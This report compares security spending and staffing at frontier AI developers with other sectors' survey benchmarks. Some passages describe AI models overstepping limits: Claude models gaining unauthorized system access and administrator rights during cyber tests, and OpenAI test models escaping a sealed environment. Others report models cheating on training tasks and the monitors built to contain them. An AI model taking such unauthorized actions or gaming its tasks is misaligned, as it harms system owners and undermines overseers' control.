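# How Security Spending at Frontier AI Developers Compares with Other Sectors

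## What counts as security spending, and what does an AI developer have to protect?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Governments and criminals have reasons to steal from them, and the developers pay engineers, guards and outside testers to prevent it. No such developer appears to publish a full security budget, so anyone judging whether they spend enough has to estimate their spending and compare it with that of banks, defense contractors, nuclear weapons laboratories and the largest cloud companies. These comparisons are easy to get wrong, mostly because people count different things as security spending or divide the total by different measures.

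### What there is to steal

A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored in files. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* because they combine the computing power, data and engineering that go into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights can use the model without having to train it, but still needs its architecture, or internal layout, and computing power to run it. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The computing power was estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

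A developer cannot recall stolen model weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. The card works only if the bank's systems accept it, while a copied model runs on the thief's own machines. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers who release weights on purpose can no longer watch how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace abuse to its source. A theft leaves the developer in the same position. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the thief could also strip out the model's safeguards and distribute the altered version at scale. Running and adapting the largest models takes a lot of hardware and skill, which somewhat limits who could benefit from a theft, but the well-resourced groups that have both are also the ones best able to carry it out.

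Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques that make training cheaper or models better, are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who learns the techniques can save years. Weights take up terabytes, so a developer can keep them on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves. A training technique may be short enough to explain in one conversation, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Protecting it depends less on secure storage and more on restricting how people work.

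Training data matters too, though RAND noted that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from firms that also sell to others. Customer data is a more ordinary asset, and thieves already take it from AI companies. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that intruders at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other firms, accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at Notion, one of its customers.

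AI developers also have to protect the integrity of training. An attacker who slips altered data or code into a training run can change how the finished model behaves without copying anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for checks that only trusted code and hardware are used to build a model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. RAND, however, identified one certain and one debatable case of a leading model leaking permanently, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

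The nearest case in 2026 is the breach at Fireworks AI, which exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) says the exposed material included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Neither article mentions a frontier developer's weights.

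This record may offer little reassurance. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know about never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups go undetected for years.

### What belongs in the total

Security spending here means what an organization pays to protect its own systems, people, buildings and secrets. It covers salaries for engineers who build defenses, analysts who watch for intruders at all hours and, in the most demanding programs, researchers who hunt for unreported software flaws. It also covers tools and services such as encryption, login systems and software that blocks unapproved programs on laptops. Physical security includes guards, locks and sweeps for hidden devices. Vetting includes checking the people a company hires and running a program to spot insiders who might steal; for protection against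 strong state attackers, RAND would also vet investors. Supply chain work includes reviewing vendors, keeping an inventory of outside software and auditing hardware. The company also pays outsiders to test these measures through independent audits, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities.

Some security rules take up researchers' time, which accountants are unlikely to record as security spending. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists rules that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and that holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. RAND's experts argued most about upper-end measures like these, which hurt productivity and collaboration. A developer with strict rules and a modest budget could be better protected than its spending suggests.

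People often mistake three other kinds of spending for security spending. The first is what large technology companies spend on building security products to sell, which mostly protects customers. The second is spending on safeguards against misuse, such as filters that stop a user from getting help with a weapon. Anthropic kept these apart from security in its policy, with a Deployment Standard for misuse and a Security Standard for theft. The two are easy to confuse in practice. For example, a reward for finding a flaw in the company's network is security spending, but a reward for finding a prompt that defeats the model's refusals is spending on misuse safeguards. The third is money, credits or free model access that a developer gives to help other organizations defend themselves, which may do a great deal of good but does little directly to protect the developer's own weights.

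Security spending overlaps somewhat with spending to prevent misuse. An attacker can imitate a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers, so RAND includes monitoring for suspicious queries among its protections for weights. Such monitoring should count as security spending when its purpose is to stop copying, but outsiders can rarely tell its purpose from a company's accounts.

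### How much protection the money is meant to buy

A security budget means little unless we know which attackers it is meant to stop. RAND sorts attackers by the money, people and skill behind an operation and defines five corresponding security levels. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should likely stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
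| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights, insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on data leaving |
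| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, the top level of its scale, and that doing so would likely take help from the national security community. The scale is still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt from May 2026 to write requirements for that level, takes its terminology from RAND.

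RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Any cost estimate for the upper levels is subject to the same disagreement. RAND also stressed that extra investment against one route, such as software attacks, does not make up for a gap in another, such as bribed staff, so two companies with equal budgets can be at different levels.

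Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard applies to models that could seriously help someone build chemical or biological weapons. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a high degree of protection against most attackers who try to steal these models' weights. The standard covered politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups that have state-level backing and can build new kinds of attack from unknown software flaws.

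It also left out "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This makes the standard narrower on this point than RAND's SL3, whose definition includes insiders without that exception.

Anthropic kept these exclusions in February 2026 but changed the reason for them. The 2025 policy said that testing should confirm the model would not add much to such attackers' ability to do harm. The 2026 document says that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", which bears directly on whether present spending is enough.

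### One budget, several percentages

Analysts usually express a security budget as a ratio so that they can compare companies of different sizes. That ratio depends heavily on the denominator. For example, a hypothetical developer spends $200 million a year on security and has sales of $10 billion. It spends $8 billion on the chips, data centers and cloud services that train and run its models, and another $500 million on ordinary information technology such as laptops and office software. Of its 10,000 employees, 600 work on security.

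| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | $200 million ÷ $10 billion | 2.0% |
| Share of compute spending | $200 million ÷ $8 billion | 2.5% |
| Share of IT budget, compute included | $200 million ÷ $8.5 billion | 2.4% |
| Share of IT budget, compute left out | $200 million ÷ $500 million | 40% |
| Security headcount share | 600 ÷ 10,000 | 6.0% |

The company's security spending can look very low or very high depending on the row. The two IT figures differ most. This problem is specific to AI, because computers are most of a frontier developer's business instead of just supporting it. The IT budget covers all spending on information technology, so it should include compute, but a figure of 2.4% on that basis is hardly comparable with the same figure at an insurer. Headcount share avoids this problem, and Anthropic used it when estimating that ASL-3 security takes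 roughly 5–10% of employees. But it leaves out any security that a company buys instead of hiring for.

Fast growth distorts the ratios further. Suppose the invented company's revenue and compute spending double the next year, its security budget rises by half to $300 million, and it now has 900 security staff among 13,000 employees. Security spending falls from 2.0% to 1.5% of revenue, while security staff rise from 6.0% to 6.9% of employees. A critic could cite the first change as evidence that security is falling behind, and the company could cite the second as evidence that it isn't.

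Salaries and software subscriptions recur every year, but some protection requires a large one-time investment. RAND warned that reaching the highest level of security would mean rethinking how companies build data centers, and that some of the work could take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that may eventually need this level to start planning buildings, personnel vetting and supply chain checks early.

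If the invented company puts $300 million into an isolated facility in its first year, its security spending that year rises to $500 million, or 5% of revenue. If its accountants spread the cost over ten years, the figure is $230 million, or 2.3%. Cash paid out shows a company's current effort, while the spread-out figure is better for comparing it with an older institution that built its physical defenses decades ago.

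A developer that rents computers pays for the provider's guards and locks through its cloud bill, where they count as compute spending. RAND observed that organizations gain a range of protections simply by using modern cloud providers, which guard their own data centers. Anthropic, for example, offers its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. If 1% of the invented company's $8 billion in compute spending goes to the provider's security, the total cost of protecting its models rises from $200 million to $280 million, or from 2.0% to 2.8% of revenue. A developer with its own data centers would pay such costs directly and appear to spend more on security for the same protection.

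Renting machines shifts security spending to the provider, but the developer still bears some of the risk. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the second Fireworks intrusion began at an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. The attackers went from there into Fireworks' own development machines and took customers' data.

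## What is publicly known about security staff and spending at frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers publish few of the numbers needed to calculate such ratios. The best available figures are for headcount rather than spending, and the most detailed ones come from Anthropic. The figures vary in reliability, depending on whether the company disclosed them, journalists reported them from unnamed sources, or outsiders inferred them.

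| Developer | Item | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5–10% of employees (2025) | Disclosed |
| Anthropic | Moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy for a time (2026) | Disclosed |
| Anthropic | Recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch for insider threats | Reported |
| OpenAI | Moved a quarter of its production engineers to security (August 2026) | Reported, from one unnamed person |
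| OpenAI | Hired from the CIA | Reported |
| Meta | Closed its superintelligence lab's building to other staff | Reported |

None of these items is a security budget or a full count of security staff. Estimating either requires assumptions about company size, pay and what counts as security work.

### Anthropic

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of employees to do security and "security-adjacent" work. This estimate is useful but vague, because "security-adjacent" could cover only people such as the engineers who run login systems, or it could also include reliability, privacy, office IT and the teams that stop customers misusing the models. At a company of 4,000 people, 5–10% is 200 to 400 staff. If half of them do only adjacent work, the core security team has 100 to 200 people, or 2.5–5% of employees. A rival of the same size with the same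 core team would report half the percentage if it counted only core staff, and so would seem to take security less seriously.

Anthropic also wrote this as an expectation, not a minimum, so it could have met the standard with 4% of its employees without breaking its policy. It was also partly a forecast, because all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2, a lower standard meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, when the policy took effect. Claude Opus 4 came under ASL-3 later that month, so the company had probably built much of the system by then.

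The estimate also leaves out the policy's higher level, ASL-4, which would protect weights against theft by states. Anthropic planned to require at least that level for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development, but it left the details to a later update. If keeping out states takes more people than keeping out criminals, which seems very likely, 5–10% is closer to a minimum than a target for the most capable models.

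In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided that its defenses were falling behind. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team began a company-wide push in early April that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring could not handle. It was also adding infrastructure too quickly for a security operation of fixed size to keep up.

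Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

The teams reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. They made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating and retired old infrastructure configurations. They set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to copy weights out. Work like this probably needs the engineers who built each service, because a security specialist can't easily tell which outside connections a program uses, and blocking the wrong one may break a product.

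If all 150 engineers worked on this full-time for three months, they put in about 37 person-years. The figure for security alone could be lower, because some of that time went to reliability and privacy, or higher, because Anthropic did not say how many researchers also took part. Much of this work might not appear in a security budget, since the engineers may well have stayed on their product teams' payroll. The largest loss may have been the features they would otherwise have built.

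Anthropic's view that its exposure had outgrown its defenses suggests that it had too few security staff before April. But much of the work in the push was a one-time cleanup, and hiring permanent staff for it would have left the company with too many people afterwards. Knowing whether the permanent team also grew would help settle the question, but Anthropic gave no figure for that in its August account.

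This effort still left a gap in the security of model evaluations. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, which ran in another organization's environment where internet access had been left open by mistake. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, but it acknowledged that the spring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests live but had mostly just reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. RAND's warning that investment against one route does not make up for a gap in another applies here, although the danger came from the company's own models rather than a thief.

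Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and held back the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. In the meantime it built automatic monitors that can block a model's action, end the task and alert a person. Whether this counts as security spending is debatable. A barrier that keeps a model from breaking out mostly protects other people's systems, but it may also stop an intruder from stealing the model's weights, and the same engineers may build it for both purposes. Banks have no real equivalent, so headcount comparisons will get harder as developers assign more people to containing their models.

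Another pause in April was for quality control and was not part of the security push, although it took up staff time in the same weeks. For roughly a month, Anthropic froze changes to the simulated tasks it uses in training because models were learning to cheat on some of them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and fixed them before putting them back.

### What Anthropic told investors

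Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, on October 26, 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that over 90 pages cover risks to the business. Anthropic disclosed in the filing that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model found a password and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims of their own or had tried to avoid supervision.

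Anthropic also warned investors that misaligned behavior by its models, which write a large and growing share of its code, could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Its security staff therefore have to worry about the software agents working inside the company as well as the people.

Developers can also use such agents for defense. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. The cost of running a model for this purpose is probably recorded as compute spending rather than security spending. A developer that automates much of its defense could therefore become safer while its security headcount share falls, so comparing that share with a 5–10% benchmark could be misleading.

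Anthropic also warned, in a passage Nolan quoted, that the insurance industry as a whole may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning was about AI incidents in general, but it would apply to a theft of weights that led to a catastrophe. A company that cannot insure against a loss has more reason to pay for prevention, but only up to a point. If the damage exceeded the company's value, most of it would fall on other people, and the company's owners would have no financial reason to spend enough to prevent it.

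Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 2 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a passage from the amended version in which Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more of them. Anthropic added that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join. These risks are reasons to spend money on background checks and monitoring for insider threats, neither of which directly protects computers.

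Constantin was summarizing an investigation by the Financial Times, which also reported that Anthropic had recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. Anthropic confirmed to the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and monitors insider risk, but the claim about recruiting comes from a person familiar with its plans. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt. Such a council may help a company understand states, but its members should not be counted as security staff.

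### OpenAI

OpenAI describes itself as one of the most targeted organizations in the world and says it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. The best indication of scale comes from a November 2026 Reuters investigation, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Two people familiar with an effort to secure the company's internal systems said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of it. One of them said that in August Sottiaux had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

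The reported quarter is a share of OpenAI's production engineers, not of the whole company. That would mean 25 people moved if the group had 100 engineers, or 250 if it had 1,000. The claim comes from one unnamed person, but it resembles what Anthropic had disclosed about its own work in the spring. Both companies apparently borrowed engineers who already knew the systems, which is quicker than hiring and vetting specialists.

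The move came the month after OpenAI disclosed in July that models being tested had escaped a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw. The incident also involved the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the move and the disclosure are connected.

Two OpenAI employees had told top executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to emails The New York Times viewed for *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. In this account, OpenAI was short of time more than money, so a larger security budget might not have changed the decision.

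The complaints Reuters uncovered are mostly about espionage, and they go back further. Five people familiar with the matter said some employees had raised concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. These employees argued to top executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

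The main example was OpenAI's code. The company kept most of it in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their jobs. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred a spy, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on the messaging service Slack.

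OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. One of the five people agreed that the company restricts access to sensitive work. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a spy could learn valuable techniques from the rest of the code, rather than about the weights, and an outsider can't settle that without seeing the code.

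The critics' account deserves some weight because five people gave it and OpenAI's reply did not deny that the shared repository exists, though they may have been describing practices that the company has since changed. Even if they are right about everything, OpenAI did not necessarily spend too little. Splitting up a repository takes some engineering, and the main drawback after that is that researchers can no longer look at each other's work whenever they like. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, security is limited by management's willingness to slow down rather than by money.

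A criminal case from October 2026 can also be read in two ways. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond when Reuters asked for comment.

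OpenAI presented its recent actions as evidence that its security program works, and it did find the device. Several former employees told Reuters that the news did not surprise them. If the charge is true, someone OpenAI had hired and given a badge got a recorder into an executive meeting room. More spending on network defenses would not have prevented that.

OpenAI has spent money on physical security and on people with knowledge of espionage. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security. Constantin also cited the Financial Times' findings that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and had closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board.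 Senior people like these are expensive, but outsiders can infer very little from a handful of appointments about the size of the teams under them.

OpenAI's $1 billion cyberdefense pledge doesn't belong in its security spending because it is meant to protect other organizations. Its safety staff of about 200 doesn't belong in its security headcount either, because safety teams mostly study how models behave and how people might misuse them. A few may do work that also protects weights, such as watching for customers who try to copy a model through its answers, but counting all 200 could badly overstate the size of the security team.

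### Labs inside larger companies

Security spending on the AI labs at Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI is hard to separate from other security spending, because each lab belongs to a company with many other things to protect. The Financial Times reported that Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval before they visit. Meta probably pays for the building's security from the same budget that covers its other offices. Google DeepMind shares a parent with Google's search and cloud businesses, and xAI is part of SpaceX.

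Suppose a parent company has 100,000 employees, of whom 3,000 work on security for the whole group. Its AI lab has 3,000 employees and another 100 security staff of its own. If an analyst assigns the shared team in proportion to headcount, the lab gets 90 of them, for a total of 190. If the analyst instead estimates that a third of the shared team's effort goes to protecting the lab, the total is 1,100. Neither answer is wrong, because a team that secures the company's login system protects everyone at once. A comparison between such a lab and a standalone company like Anthropic should therefore give a range, which may be too wide to be much use.

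Spending is also hard to compare with that of Chinese developers because several of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released the weights of leading models for anyone to download. A company that gives its weights away does not need to pay to keep them secret, although it still has unreleased models, training techniques and customer data to protect. Low security spending at such a company would therefore be weaker evidence of underinvestment than it would be at OpenAI or Anthropic.

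### Why company filings describe security without pricing it

In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules on what listed companies must tell investors about cybersecurity. The rules do not require companies to disclose their security budgets or the number of security staff. A company must describe in its annual report how it identifies and manages serious cyber risks, how its board oversees them, what expertise the responsible managers have and whether it uses outside assessors. If it decides that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, it normally has four business days to report it.

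One reason for caution about disclosure is that attackers can read filings too. Companies argued this while the SEC was drafting the rules, and the SEC removed some of the detail it had first proposed. The argument is strong for descriptions of particular defenses but weaker for a single spending total, which would be of little use to an attacker trying to get in.

The difficulty of comparing companies' figures is a more serious obstacle. Without a standard definition of security spending, a company could raise its figure by relabeling some of its reliability engineers as security staff, and investors might reward it for that. Ordinary accounts do not help much because companies usually report expenses under headings such as research and development or general administration, and security staff can fall under any of them. Companies do have to put figures on major obligations such as large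 contracts, which is how Mills could report $750 billion in computing commitments at Anthropic.

The SEC's annual-report rules do not apply to a prospectus, in which companies mostly list what could go wrong. These lists are a poor guide to how much a company does about security, because lawyers write them partly to protect the company if investors later sue, and so tend to include every risk they can think of. Anthropic's statement that fake applicants had already targeted it is more informative than most because it describes something that happened. Anthropic's first annual report should describe more fully how it manages security, but the company need not disclose what it spends. A developer that has not sold shares to the public, in the United States or elsewhere, generally does not have to publish even a description.

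### What job postings and staff profiles can add

Outsiders can try to infer headcount from job advertisements and from profiles on sites like LinkedIn. Advertisements are most useful for showing what kinds of security work a company does or plans. For example, a company that advertises for an insider-risk investigator either has an insider-risk program or plans one. Most job advertisements in California must also include a salary range, which helps with cost estimates, but the range excludes stock, which can be a large part of pay at an AI developer.

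Job advertisements are much less useful for measuring the size of a security team. An advertisement shows only that a company wants to hire someone. One advertisement may cover five hires, and another may stay up for months after the company has filled the job. Twice as many advertisements could mean that a team is growing fast or that people keep leaving it.

Public profiles describe people who have been hired, but counting them misses some security staff, who have good reasons not to post one. Someone who guards model weights is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, and a former intelligence officer may never have had a public profile. Relying on job titles can also inflate the count, because an engineer with "security" in their title may build security features for customers or work on stopping misuse.

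The invented company from earlier has 10,000 employees, 600 of them in security. Suppose 7,000 employees have profiles, including only 300 of the security staff, and a search for "security" also picks up 75 people who do something else. The analyst finds 375 people. That is 5.4% of the 7,000 profiles, which is close to the true 6.0% only because the two errors partly cancel. It is 3.75% of the company's official headcount. With this kind of estimate, an analyst can probably distinguish a company with 1% of its staff in security from one with 10%, but can't distinguish 5% from 7%.

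Profile counts also lag behind changes in staffing. Anthropic's 150 borrowed engineers presumably kept their product titles, so a profile count in May 2026 would have missed most of the extra effort then under way.

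## What do industry surveys say companies normally spend on security?

Ordinary companies rarely publish their security budgets either, so figures for normal spending come mostly from surveys of chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who run companies' security programs. Some of the most detailed free figures come from an annual survey by IANS, a research and advisory firm, and Artico Search, which recruits security executives. In 2025 the average company in this survey spent 10.9% of its IT budget on security, or 0.69% of its revenue.

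IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* is based on a survey of 587 CISOs conducted between April and August 2025. Their budgets grew by an average of 4% in a year and their teams by 7%. Pay took up 39% of the budget, software 29% and outsourcing 12%. The rest went to projects, hardware, training and discretionary spending.

About 500 executives took part in the 2026 edition, published in September. Hinton (2026) reported in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that budgets grew by 5% on average, but median growth was zero because 45% of respondents had flat budgets and another 10% had cuts. Budgets grew by 14% at venture-backed companies and by 1% at government bodies and nonprofits. The 2025 figures for security spending as a share of IT budget and of revenue still appear to be the latest public ones.

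| Year | Share of IT budget, average | Share of IT budget, median | Share of revenue, average | Share of revenue, median | Average budget growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8.6% | 7.0% | 0.50% | 0.21% | – |
| 2021 | 9.9% | 8.0% | 0.49% | 0.20% | 16% |
| 2022 | 9.9% | 7.0% | 0.48% | 0.23% | 17% |
| 2023 | 11.6% | 8.0% | 0.63% | 0.32% | 6% |
| 2024 | 13.2%, later revised to 11.9% | 8.3% | 0.69% | 0.32% | 8% |
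| 2025 | 10.9% | – | 0.69% | – | 4% |
| 2026 | – | – | – | – | 5% |

IANS's *2024 Security Budget Benchmark Summary Report* (2024) reports medians that are much lower than the averages. In 2024, companies spent an average of 0.69% of revenue on security, but the median was only 0.32%, because a minority with very high shares pulled the average up. A company that spent 0.4% of its revenue on security would have spent a larger share than most companies in the survey, but little more than half the average share.

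Year-to-year changes in these ratios are not very reliable. Between 2022 and 2023, the average share of revenue spent on security rose by nearly a third, while security budgets grew by only 6%. If the same companies had answered both surveys, their revenue would have had to fall by about 19%, which is hard to believe for a year without a recession. The median rose even faster than the average, so a few extreme answers can't explain the jump. A different mix of companies probably took part. The budget growth figures are more reliable because each CISO compares their company's budget with its budget a year earlier.

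The revision of the 2024 figure from 13.2% to 11.9% is also hard to explain. The survey stayed open until December 2024, after IANS had published the 13.2% figure, so late responses may have lowered the average. But the hundred or so late respondents would have had to report an average of roughly 3% to bring it down to 11.9%. Security's share of IT spending fell by 1 or 2.3 percentage points in 2025, depending on which 2024 figure is right.

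IANS attributed that fall to a rebound in IT spending, driven by AI and cloud infrastructure. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) found the same pattern among 355 CISOs at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Their security budgets rose by 5%, but security's share of IT spending fell because other technology took most of the new money. Growth in other technology spending is therefore starting to lower security's share at ordinary companies, a milder version of the effect that compute spending has at AI developers.

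### What other surveys measure

The research firm Gartner forecasts how much organizations worldwide will spend on security products and services. Gartner (2025) put the total for 2025 at $213 billion. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner's latest forecast for 2026 is $247.5 billion, up 12.7% at constant exchange rates. Gartner (2024) lists spending on security software, security services and network security, but not on the salaries of companies' own security staff. These totals are useful to security vendors, but a company can't use them to work out what share of its revenue to spend on security.

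Gartner's 12.7% growth rate is more than twice the 5% in the IANS survey. Gartner leaves out salaries, but that explains only part of the difference. If pay makes up 37% of a budget and doesn't grow, while everything else grows by 12.7%, the whole budget still grows by 8%. Another likely reason is that Gartner adds up total dollars spent, so the biggest buyers count most, whereas IANS gives every company the same weight.

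Gartner also collects budget ratios, but it sells the full results to clients. One such benchmark, *Consult the Board* (2024), had 23 respondents, so a single company could move any percentage by more than four points.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* leaves out the current year's security capital spending, such as large equipment purchases. A company that compared its whole security budget with such a benchmark would seem to spend more relative to other companies than it does.

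Survey averages can be confusing. A 2026 survey by IANS and RH-ISAC, a group through which retail and hospitality companies share security information, covered more than 200 CISOs in those industries. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, the average company spent 3.9% of its revenue on IT and 5.8% of its IT budget on security. Multiplying those gives 0.23% of revenue for security, but the survey reported 0.75%.

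All three averages could be correct. Suppose nine companies each spend 2% of revenue on IT and 4% of their IT budget on security, so security takes 0.08% of revenue. A tenth company, a small online business, spends 20% of revenue on IT and a quarter of that on security, so security takes 5% of revenue. On average, the ten companies spend 3.8% of revenue on IT and 6.1% of their IT budget on security. Multiplying those averages gives 0.23%, but the average share of revenue spent on security is 0.57%, about seven times the share at nine of the ten companies. Different CISOs may also have answered different questions in the real survey, which would add to the mismatch.

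### Who answers and what they count

In the 2025 IANS survey, 88% of the CISOs worked in the United States. Nearly half of the companies had revenue of $1 billion or less, and 15% had more than $10 billion. Financial companies and technology companies each made up 21% of the sample. IANS recruits people who answered the year before and finds others through CISO audiences. It offers them a free copy of the results instead of money. A company with nobody in charge of security is unlikely to take part, so the survey's spending averages are probably higher than those for companies in general.

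IANS says that no outside party pays for or influences the survey. But the people who supply the numbers also use them to ask for money. In the 2024 edition, 67% of CISOs said they used share of IT budget to inform their requests for money and staff, and 52% used share of revenue. If many companies base their budgets on last year's average, this year's average partly reflects last year's.

Security vendors have a more obvious interest in high numbers. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey commissioned by Exabeam, which sells security software, in which 95% of organizations planned to raise their security budgets in 2026 and 74% expected double-digit growth. Only 45% of CISOs in the IANS survey actually got an increase that year, and reported budgets are better evidence than planned ones. Optimism may explain part of the difference, since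 64% of CISOs in the IANS survey expect an increase in 2027, according to *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026). The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders worldwide and found that over 80% were continuing to increase budgets into 2027.

Most of these surveys measure the budget a CISO controls, which can leave out a lot of security spending. None of the eight IANS budget categories is specifically for guards, locks or buildings. Those costs often belong to a separate corporate security department. In Security Magazine's *2025 Security Benchmark Report* (2025), which surveys the heads of such departments, only about 13% of respondents reported to the head of IT. A company that spends heavily on physical security could therefore look average in a CISO survey.

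CISO surveys can also miss security work by product engineers, which usually stays in the engineering budget. Gartner research described in ITPro's *Businesses spend just 5% of budgets on IT security* gives the similar example of security training that the human resources department pays for. New AI tools are adding to the problem, as Hinton reported that 38% of organizations fund AI for security through IT, data or innovation budgets.

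### Turning headcount into a budget

An outsider can use the payroll share to estimate a company's security budget from the size of its security team. In the IANS survey, the share stayed between 37% and 39% from 2021 to 2026, and was 37% in the final year. At 37%, a company spends about $2.70 on security in total for every dollar of security pay, so a team of 100 people who cost $200,000 each would imply a budget of about $54 million.

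The estimate depends heavily on the payroll share, which an outsider usually has to guess. If pay made up 45% of the budget, the total for the same team of 100 would be about $44 million. At 35%, it would be about $57 million.

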